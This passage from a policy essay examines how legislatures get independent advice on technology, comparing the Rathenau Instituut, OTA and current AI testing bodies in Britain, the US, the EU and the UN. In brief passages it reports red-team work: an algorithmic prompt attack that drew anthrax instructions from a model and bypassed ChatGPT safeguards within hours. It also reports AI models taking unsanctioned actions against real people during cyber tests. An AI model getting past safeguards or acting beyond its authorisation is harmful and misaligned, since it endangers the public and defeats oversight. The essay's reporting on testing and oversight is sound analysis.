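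The Rathenau Instituut sets its own work programme every two years. Under the institute's founding decree, the education and science minister must send the programme to both chambers of parliament (Ministerie van OCW, *Aanbieding werkprogramma Rathenau Instituut aan Eerste en Tweede Kamer*). The minister also sends them the annual report, most recently in June 2026 (Ministerie van OCW, *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2026).

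The Dutch institute can therefore begin work on a technology before any committee has noticed it, which makes it better suited to early warning than OPECST, which relies on referrals. The Rathenau Instituut's *Work Programme 2025-2026* (2025) sets an aim broad enough to cover almost any topic, which is to clarify how new knowledge and technology can help with urgent social problems while respecting public values.

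The drawback is a weaker connection with parliament. The institute can start a study without a request from parliament, so nobody there has committed to reading the result. Cash and colleagues would expect an adviser this distant from parliament to be more credible but less relevant.

The institute is also less independent of politics than its agenda suggests. The education ministry funds it and commissioned its evaluation in 2024, so Dutch members of parliament who want to check the government's claims about AI rely on an adviser that the government pays for. The decree protects the institute's choice of subjects, but a minister could still weaken the institute by cutting its budget.

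After the 2024 evaluation, the Rathenau Instituut replaced its single programme council with six groups, each attached to a part of its programme. A board member chairs each group, which also includes "critical friends" from outside the institute, according to its *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). The change may bring in more of the people whom a technology affects, which would help the institute's legitimacy, but it is too early to tell because most of the groups first met only at the end of 2025.

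### Closures in Denmark and Flanders

More than 20 bodies that advise parliaments on technology now belong to the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), which helps small offices share work. For its 2024 conference in Oslo, on AI and democracy, members wrote national chapters on elections, the use of AI in parliaments and democratic control of the technology. TAB, the German office, reports that it then gave the Bundestag a German version of the summary. But the network cannot protect its members' budgets, and two well-known members lost their funding within about a year of each other.

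The Danish Board of Technology was famous for its consensus conferences, at which ordinary citizens questioned experts and wrote the conclusions themselves. Sclove wanted this kind of public participation in the United States. A new Danish government took office in October 2011 and withdrew the Board's funding in its first budget. The Board survived as a private foundation that has to find clients and grants.

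The Flemish Parliament in Belgium closed its Institute for Society and Technology at the end of 2012. Politicians and outside experts had held equal numbers of seats on its board, an arrangement much closer to Guston's idea of double accountability than OTA's was. The institute lasted little more than a decade, although Guston's theory would have predicted a long life.

The main reason given in both cases, as for OTA, was to save money, but the budgets were too small for the savings to matter much to the public finances. A more likely explanation is that too few politicians thought they would miss the work. The Danish case also shows that good relations with the public can't replace support in parliament, because the citizens who attended a consensus conference had no vote on the budget.

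### Does a government majority help?

In a parliamentary system, the government usually has a majority in the elected chamber, or at least must prevent a majority from forming against it. Ministries draft most of the important bills and have their own experts. Opposition members have the most to gain from independent advice, but the majority decides whether to pay for it.

Germany's history partly fits this account. An opposition party proposed the office, and the Bundestag did not create it for 16 years. But the same party voted for it after returning to power, which suggests that governments will sometimes fund an adviser that may embarrass them, perhaps because they expect to be in opposition again one day.

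A secure majority can also make an adviser less threatening, because a government that can safely ignore a report has little reason to interfere with it or punish its authors. When OTA reported on taggants, either side in Congress could have gained votes from a slanted conclusion. The German ministry, by contrast, could draft its law on digital violence whether or not the deepfakes study supported it.

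On balance, parliamentary government probably makes it easier for an advisory body to stay neutral but harder for it to have influence. Having more than two parties may also help. Germany's five parliamentary groups have to form coalitions, so a group that blocked every inconvenient study would soon have its own proposals blocked. In Congress, a consensus rule would let either party veto the other's proposals, with no third party to mediate.

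Needing expert advice more than other legislatures did not make Congress more willing to pay for it. Because Congress writes its own laws, it should in theory value its own experts more than other legislatures do. But Republicans in Congress closed OTA while a Democrat was president, when they had the most reason to want it.

The European offices may have survived as much because of their small size as because of their rules. POST has less than a tenth of the staff that OTA had, and its short briefings give opponents little to attack. The European record is therefore a poor guide to how a larger body would fare if its findings could delay the release of a valuable AI model. None of these offices has had to defend a finding against companies with that much at stake.

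## What makes advanced AI harder to assess independently?

OTA also studied industries that had more information than it did, weapons that governments kept secret and questions on which experts disagreed. AI mostly makes these problems worse, but it adds two new ones. New models now appear before anyone can finish a full-length study of the old ones, and publishing a test can ruin it because companies may train their next models on the questions.

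### Experts with a stake in the answer

OpenAI gives its roughly 4,000 employees more stock than any other tech startup in history, an average of $1.5 million each, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. The Commerce Department's testing office, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, enough to cover the average stock awards of six OpenAI employees, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

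Universities are the obvious place to find experts without such a stake, but companies produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Technology companies also fund academics. In a neighbouring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from leading journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, such as a grant, a joint paper or a job. Fewer than half of those papers disclosed the tie. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had ties, but those who had written six or more of the papers almost always did.

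If an adviser recruited the most eminent specialists in that field, most of them would have links to the companies. Two of Blair's criteria for good advice, authority and independence, would then conflict. AI research may be becoming less dependent on the companies in one respect, since the share of top-conference papers with Big Tech funding is falling. But *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), which covers about 49,800 papers, also finds that the funded work increasingly influences what other researchers cite.

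People also move between AI companies and the bodies that advise on them. According to Anthropic, Tino Cuéllar, who had co-led California's working group on frontier AI, became a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026 and has since joined the company. In October the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined the same trust, which can appoint most of Anthropic's board. Less than three weeks earlier, Harvard had announced that he was stepping down as an adviser on AI, a role in which he had helped secure access to Anthropic's models (The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026)). Nothing suggests that either man acted improperly, but each move leaves legislators with one fewer disinterested expert.

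Congress borrows some of its technical staff through fellowships, which critics say too often have links to the technology industry. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports a similar complaint about a White House adviser and the staff he hired, who had ties to a non-profit funded by a major Anthropic investor. Kosar told Transformer that he considers the fellowships broadly positive but asks why Congress doesn't hire such people itself.

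Conflict-of-interest rules have to work in this small market, and two cases from 2026 show how hard that is. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run its testing office, then replaced him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. But NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* cites reports that officials forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office, left after three months.

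In Britain, a government department took the more lenient approach. Matt Clifford chaired ARIA, a state agency that funds high-risk research and buys services from Anthropic. When he took a job at Anthropic in September, the department agreed he could keep the chair if he recused himself from any business where the two roles conflicted. Five days after joining the company, under pressure from MPs, he announced that he would leave ARIA, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. The chair of the Commons science committee called the overlap a clear conflict.

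Recusal works best when the question concerns one company. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) endorses a rule that nobody should evaluate a company if they or an immediate relative own shares in it. But a law on frontier AI affects every developer, so a shareholder in any of them would have to recuse themselves from the whole study.

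OTA's taggants panel instead relied on manufacturers and police officers to challenge one another. An adviser on AI could do the same, since Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about slowing AI development. The method fails when all the panellists agree for the same bad reason. Kalkar and colleagues cite research finding that independent evaluators and laboratory staff share social networks and ways of thinking about AI risk. A panel on AI would therefore need people from outside that circle, such as hospital managers or specialists in labour law.

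Kosar also argues that Congress can do without researchers at the cutting edge, as long as its advisers know much more than its members. Britain has exceeded that standard by exempting its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits. The institute has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The concentration of expertise therefore seems to set advanced AI apart from other technologies only in degree, and money can reduce the difference.

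### Models that only their makers can run

Nobody outside an AI company can test an unreleased model without the company's permission, whereas OTA could test taggants by blowing up cars. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release a week earlier, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

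Legislators may not even know what evidence exists. In January a member of the British Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their newest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it is testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

An assessor can learn only some of what they need by running the model. Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to see training data, error rates, complaints and records of how people use a system. Developers hold some of this information and their customers hold the rest, if anyone has collected it. Michigan's state auditors asked the unemployment agency for data about an algorithm it used. The agency depended on an outside developer for the data and failed to supply it reliably, completely or on time, which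 delayed later audits. A legislature could have the same trouble if it had power over a department but not over its supplier.

Advisers can study some advanced AI without the companies' cooperation. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the US testing office has published assessments of two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Another Chinese one, Kimi K3, was competitive with some of the world's leading systems when it came out in July. An adviser could learn a lot from such models about what AI can do, but not about a particular American company's safeguards and internal records.

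Companies do not control all records of incidents. In August the British institute disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its own cyber tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The following month, both companies promised to let independent evaluators work inside their laboratories with access similar to an employee's. Disputes soon followed over what those evaluators could publish.

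Governments already deal with privately held evidence in other fields. Drug companies hold the trial data for new medicines, and American regulators review that data before the medicines can be sold. Congress could demand similar access to AI models. OTA's Board could subpoena documents, and no voluntary evaluator has a comparable power.

### Two generations in one study

A National Academies study of frontier AI that began in mid-2025 and took 18 months, the Academies' average when Blair testified, would have finished around the end of 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, as Dir.bg's *Стотици влиятелни личности подписаха писмо с призив за забрана* notes, and had GPT-6 Astra ready by September 2026. A single laboratory would therefore have produced two new generations of models, plus smaller upgrades, before the study was finished.

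The two models came out about 13 months apart. If OpenAI kept to that interval, every 18-month study would span at least one new release, and about four in ten would span two. A study lasting 26 months, the average for OTA's reports, would always span two. One interval is weak evidence of a schedule, but OpenAI would have to slow down considerably before an 18-month study was likely to end with the same generation it began with.

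The evidence in a report is also older than the report. The main figures in GAO's Spotlight on AI in health care were nine months old when it came out. With the same delay, a study published in December 2026 would describe the situation in March. It would miss Mythos and the US government's decision in June to block Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds.

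Measures also become outdated. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, would have been a natural choice for a study of coding ability in mid-2025. By February 2026, OpenAI had declared it no longer useful. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that models had seen some of the problems during training, and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Researchers who had relied on the benchmark would have needed a new measure less than halfway through their study, and could not have compared their early results directly with the later ones.

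But assessors can work much faster than this. The British institute released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. In another test, its staff used an algorithm to send an AI system thousands of prompts until it produced instructions for making anthrax. They got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. Germany's parliament had a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's launch, although its office later took more than three years to study deepfakes.

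AI tools could also speed up an adviser's own work. They could have summarised the old explosives tests for OTA in an afternoon, although they could not have increased the number of police chiefs who returned the questionnaire. Outside reviewers, whose approval helps specialists to trust a report, would still need time to read and argue. An adviser that relied heavily on Claude or ChatGPT would depend on the companies it was assessing.

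Many of the questions legislators ask change more slowly than AI models do. One is whether AI companies should choose and pay their evaluators, which does not depend on which model is newest. Kalkar and colleagues see the same danger here as before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take their securities to whichever rating agency gave the best grade.

The pace of AI therefore worsens an existing problem for short briefings and studies of how to pay auditors, but it creates a new kind of problem for long studies of what models can do. OTA's 1979 findings about dynamite still applied in 1981, whereas a finding about GPT-5 may be wrong about GPT-6. When models change faster than a study can be finished, taking more time to be careful also makes the findings more out of date.

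### Experts who disagree about extinction

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Jacob Coxon, who was resigning from Anthropic, warned that the people building AI believe it could do so by 2030. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, had already signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe (The Independent's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*). Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with them, has long dismissed fears of extinction.

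Experts disagree about existing models too. According to The Record, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and other researchers cautioned that early claims about Mythos might overstate the immediate threat.

It is easy to find a motive for many of these positions. Darren Jones, a former British minister, wrote that some people dismiss the warnings as "marketing hype" ahead of the companies' public share sales. Coxon's warning is harder to dismiss as marketing because he gave up his job, but that does not make his forecast more accurate.

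An adviser has to turn this disagreement into something a committee can use. For example, a safety rule might cost companies $10 billion and halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Half of a panel might put that chance at 0.1% and the other half at 10%.

| Chance of the disaster without the rule | Expected saving from the rule | Saving compared with the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (sceptical half) | $0.5 billion | One-twentieth |
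| 2% | $10 billion | Equal |
| 5% (average of the panel) | $25 billion | Two and a half times |
| 10% (worried half) | $50 billion | Five times |

A consensus report that settled on 5% would please legislators because it would tell them clearly that the rule is worth having. But nobody on the panel believes the 5%, and specialists would see that the panel had hidden its disagreement, which is the most important fact about their field. If the panel didn't average its estimates and wrote only what every member could sign, it might say that the risk deserves attention, which wouldn't help legislators decide on the rule.

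A report that gave the full range would satisfy the scientists, since each side would recognise its own view. The committee would learn that the rule might be worth anywhere from a twentieth of its cost to five times its cost. Supporters and opponents could both quote the report, but it would not help undecided members decide how to vote.

News reports can also lose the caution in a finding. In a letter that Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, the British institute said it believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported "highly uncertain" as "not certain". The institute had put its judgement and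 its uncertainty in the same sentence, but the judgement made the headlines.

In the table, the rule's benefits exceed its costs only if the chance of disaster is above 2%. An adviser could make better use of disagreement by reporting that threshold, explaining why experts fall on either side of it and leaving members to decide whom they believe. This would resemble OTA's practice of setting out options. It works less well when experts also disagree about whether the rule would reduce the risk at all.

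OTA faced similar disputes. Prominent physicists disagreed about missile defence in 1984, but they could use accepted physics to calculate how long a missile's engines would burn or how many satellites a defence might need. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what a more capable model will do. The British institute wrote in its letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. The difference is one of degree, but it is large and affects the forecasts that matter most to legislators.

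### Tests that publication would spoil

The New York Times watched the British institute's anthrax test and agreed not to name the AI system, for safety reasons. Readers therefore cannot tell which company's safeguards failed, and outside scientists cannot repeat the test. The institute's first report on trends in frontier AI drew on tests of more than 30 models but presented combined results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Specialists can use combined results to follow overall trends, but not to check a finding about one model.

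Some findings also become harder to check because the company acts on them. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the institute had found a large number of weaknesses that companies fixed before release (Parallel Parliament). These fixes make the public safer, but an outsider who tries the same attack on the released model will probably see it fail and cannot tell whether it ever worked.

Assessing AI differs in kind from OTA's work because publishing a test can make it less reliable. A polygraph works the same way after scientists publish a study of it, although a guilty employee might learn something from the study. If an assessor publishes its questions and a company trains its next model on them, a high score may show only that the model has learned the answers. This is part of what happened to SWE-bench Verified. An AI assessor therefore has a scientific reason to keep its best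 tests private, even when they reveal nothing dangerous.

Officials can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders will find it hard to distinguish this from legitimate secrecy. The US testing office has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. Some critics worry that the administration might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News republished. When the Commerce Secretary lifted the ban on Anthropic's models, he said the company had dealt with the government's concerns. Scientists could not judge from that statement whether the danger had been real or whether the fix was adequate.

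The secrecy around AI differs only in degree from that around missile defence, where OTA used outside reviewers. An AI adviser could likewise let a few scientists from outside the companies inspect the hidden tests and publish their criticisms. It could also publish its methods without the dangerous details, and release test questions it no longer uses.

Under these measures, other scientists would have to trust the people who had seen the evidence, although they would normally expect to see it themselves. The choice of those people would matter as much as it did in 1984, when Warner complained that none of OTA's three reviewers sympathised with missile defence. Carter's critics could at least rework his main calculations from public physics, but someone who doubts a finding about an unreleased model cannot check it that way. An AI adviser would therefore have more reason than OTA had to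 include a qualified sceptic among its reviewers.

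## Whom do today's government AI assessment bodies answer to, and who believes them?

None of the best-known bodies that assess advanced AI works for a legislature. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart belong to government departments. The European Union's scientific panel advises the European Commission, the EU's executive. Two groups of scientists write international reports on AI for governments. Legislators can read whatever these bodies publish, but they usually can't order a study, choose the people in charge or see unpublished results.

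| Body | Who sets its agenda | Who appoints its leaders or members | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers and its own staff | The science department | The science department | The institute, as part of the government |
| US testing office | The Commerce Secretary and, increasingly, the White House | The administration | Congress, through the Commerce Department's budget | The administration |
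| EU scientific panel | The AI Act and the Commission | The Commission | The Commission | The panel writes alerts but sends them to the Commission |
| International AI Safety Report | Its chair and writers, within a scope that governments agreed | The British government chose the chair | Mainly the British government | The chair and writers |
| UN scientific panel on AI | A General Assembly resolution and the panel itself | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The UN, which supplies the secretariat | The panel |

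### Britain's institute and its ministers

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It tests models but has no power to approve or ban them, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains. No act of Parliament created it or defines its work, so a minister can change its remit with an announcement.

In February 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the UK's new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directed it towards threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London body that studies AI's effects on society, objected that this could leave a range of harms unaddressed.

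The objection was to the institute's scope, not the accuracy of its tests, as one would expect from Sclove's argument about hidden values. A security expert could find no fault with the institute's work on cyberattacks, while someone refused a loan by a biased algorithm could fairly say that the institute had stopped looking at their problem. Kyle at least made the choice in public, where MPs could challenge it.

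Companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily, and two parliamentary committees criticised this arrangement in autumn 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, pointed out that the institute has no statutory power and called for an independent oversight body that could impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. In November the Commons business and science committee reported that developers use different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Developers had told the committee they would not release unsafe models.

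The committee proposed that ministers, who answer to Parliament, decide which risks society should accept. The institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits, with powers to pause training or block a release. Leaving enforcement to the regulator should help the institute's credibility, since companies have less reason to hide weaknesses from testers who can't ban their products. But Parliament would still get much of its evidence through ministers.

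Speaking to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of Commons committees, on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted the institute's warning letter (LBC, *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). The MPs who scrutinise the government therefore heard the institute's warning from the head of the government, in passages he had chosen. The government published the letter the same day, so anyone could compare those passages with the full text (UA.News, *British PM to create AI committee*). The institute also warned in the letter that signs of AI systems improving themselves may appear only after the process has begun.

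The institute has other close links with the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites these links in suggesting that the British institute has more influence across government than the American office. The links also give the institute a single political master, which in Bimber's theory is a reason to show loyalty.

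So far, the institute's warnings have suited the government it answers to. Burnham wants AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and alarming findings strengthen his case. The institute's willingness to publish them is therefore weak evidence of its independence. A better test would be whether it published a finding that a system the government had bought was unsafe.

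### Why specialists take the British tests seriously

On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company computer network. The test had taken five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The institute wrote that this was the first time it had used the test.

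The report named the models, unlike the institute's first trends report. It also disclosed that the simulated network had no human defenders and that the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping attackers. These details let a specialist judge how far the result applies to a real company, even without access to the test. The institute also disclosed that five months' work had lasted an afternoon, which it might have kept quiet if it were mainly concerned with its reputation.

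The companies' own safety documents provide further evidence. Transformer reports that Anthropic's document for its Mythos and Fable models and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American office found. Companies want to appear well tested, but they probably wouldn't publish faults that their engineers thought were imaginary. This shows that the institute is good at finding faults, but not that it can predict the future accurately.

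The institute's forecasts are harder to check. It had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. That change raises the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to more than fivefold. Other researchers can repeat the calculation on publicly available models, but nobody can yet check whether the trend will continue.

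### An American office under the White House

The American office has had three names in three years. When the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the first one in 2025, officials said the change reflected a shift towards innovation and standards (MeriTalk, *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). The latest name uses the wording of an executive order of 29 September 2026, which tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026).

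The office kept many of its functions, but its name and priorities changed. In March 2025 Wired reported that new instructions to its outside research partners had dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". One anonymous researcher told the magazine that removing those aims spoke for itself.

These partners belonged to a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, whose name no longer includes the word "safety" either. The agency running it has not published records of its meetings or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. So outsiders can't tell whether the researchers ever influenced the office's work.

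The White House can redirect the office easily because no law sets out its duties. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would set them out. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032 and give the office a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the office needed.

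The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the office out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Some lawmakers have discussed giving it to another department, because Commerce's main mission is economic growth and a safety finding can hurt sales. The bill would make it harder to close the office or strip it of its duties. But the office would remain part of the executive branch, so Congress would have a more stable source of information but still no adviser of its own.

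CAISI's budget has stayed at $10 million for three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer also counts half of a two-year government loan, for a total of about $15 million this year. Britain's institute gets roughly six times that total, or eight times CAISI's budget without the loan.

#### Who stopped the reports

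In May 2026 the office, then called CAISI, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards so that testers could see what a model was capable of. White House officials had the office take down the announcement.

In June the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments. The instruction came from officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). It was meant to last while the government carried out a new executive order on AI models. The order asked companies to submit advanced models for review before release, and told the Treasury,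 the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified way of testing them (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work the office was already doing.

Classified tests can protect real secrets. But when the office was a civilian body, scientists outside government could judge its work mainly through the results it shared with other researchers. It now holds more evidence about unreleased models than almost anyone outside the companies, and those scientists can't examine that evidence.

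The office also lacks a permanent leader. After the White House removed Collin Burns and his successor resigned, Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, also became the office's acting director, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). In October The Information reported that three of the office's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the move was needed, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

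One argument for the move, cited by ABC News, is that an office closer to Trump could gain prominence and money. The office seems to have tested one of Anthropic's most advanced models only days before the government blocked them in June. Transformer reports that this evaluation appears to have had little effect on the decision, which was made by people the president listens to. But being closer to Trump would also give everybody else a reason to doubt the office's findings.

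Specialists seem to think more highly of the office's staff than of how it is set up. Transformer says the office has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. OpenAI has urged the government to give the office more resources, which suggests that at least one major developer values its tests. But a company may also prefer a friendly civilian tester to a security agency that could delay its products. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hopes such institutions will have non-partisan or bipartisan experts.

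#### What Congress can find out

Members of Congress have had little success getting answers about AI testing. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on restricting access to advanced models. By then the White House had a voluntary framework for testing models but had not said what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

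The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under freedom of information law for key documents about the AI testing framework. The Trump administration reached an agreement with the group in September but then declined to produce the documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, or produced any documents in response (House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint was about the department as a whole, but a committee that can't get documents from the department is unlikely to get them from the testing office inside it.

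Under the political scientist Mark Bovens's three conditions for accountability, overseers must be able to see what a body does, make it justify its conduct and impose consequences. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies these conditions to the oversight of AI and rates the US regime for AI medical devices as strong. Manufacturers must submit evidence before they can sell a device, advisory committees meet in public and the regulator can order a recall.

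By the same test, Congress has poor control over the AI testing office. Congress can't see most of the results and has struggled to get explanations. Its main sanction is to cut the budget, which would punish the people who run the tests for a decision their superiors made. Lofgren, a Democrat, could not compel an answer because her party was in the minority. Democrats will run the committees from January and can then issue subpoenas, so the change of majority may improve Congress's access more than any feature of the office does.

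### A European panel that can raise an alert

Unlike the British and American offices, the EU's scientific panel has powers set out in law. Under the AI Act, the Commission selects up to 60 members for their scientific or technical expertise. They must be independent of AI developers, publish their interests and take no instructions from anyone.

The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or believes that one meets the conditions for the Act's strictest duties. The alert must give reasons. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model, using its source code if necessary. It can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation. These powers of access would solve much of the problem Britain's institute faces when a company withholds a model.

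An alert goes to the Commission, which doesn't have to act on it. The Commission also chose the experts, so it could appoint cautious ones or ignore an alert that would start a trade dispute with Washington. Before using its powers in response to an alert, it has to inform a board of representatives from the member states. The Act doesn't require it to inform the European Parliament, which also has no part in choosing the experts.

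The panel is still better placed to give early warning than OTA's Advisory Council was, because it can raise a danger that nobody has asked about. It is too soon to know whether the Commission will act on inconvenient alerts, or whether the best specialists, many of whom have ties to developers, will be willing and able to serve.

### A report that its scientists control

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and the British government chose Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The first full edition, published in January 2025, had 96 expert contributors. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel that commented on drafts, but the writers had full discretion over the content. A second edition followed in February 2026.

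Governments could therefore criticise a finding but not delete it, which protects the text better than OTA's rules did. But none of them had to agree that the report was right, so a minister can praise it at a summit and later disregard it. The report reviews existing research and does not recommend policies, so legislators have to work out for themselves what the evidence implies for a bill.

The report's credibility depends heavily on its chair. Bengio is one of the most respected scientists in the field, but he has signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. A reader who shares Yann LeCun's scepticism about such warnings might suspect that the chair influenced what the report emphasised, even if every cited study is sound. Contributors who disagree with Bengio are the best protection against that, as long as the report explains where they differ.

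Bengio also co-chairs the UN's panel. If the two bodies reach the same conclusion, legislators should not treat this as two fully independent opinions.

### The UN panel and its missing governments

The General Assembly agreed in 2025 to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but diplomats disagreed about how independent it should be. Developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, negotiated for the developing countries, so he is not a neutral source. Both positions were reasonable. A government with few AI experts of its own may want assurance that the panel will study its problems, while scientists may worry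 that governments could use the same influence to pressure the panel over its findings.

The richer countries largely got what they wanted. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

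The American objection matters more than one vote out of 119 because the United States has, by the panel's figures, 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and its companies build many of the leading models. The panel reviews existing research and has no power to test those models. It depends on what companies and national testers choose to publish, and the American office has stopped publishing.

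Governments agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones. Those members know things that few academics do. They are too few to outvote the rest, but they could have more influence than their number suggests, because the panel includes a finding only if it has broad scientific support.

The resolution that created the panel did not say how it should set its working rules, including those on conflicts of interest. In the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, a meeting of all member governments decides such rules. Leaving the question open helped diplomats reach a deal, but critics could use the gaps to attack a report they dislike.

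#### Four months to a first report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and the economy, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Co-chair Maria Ressa said the panel was deliberately cautious and included only findings with broad scientific consensus, as The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports. A fuller report will follow in 2027.

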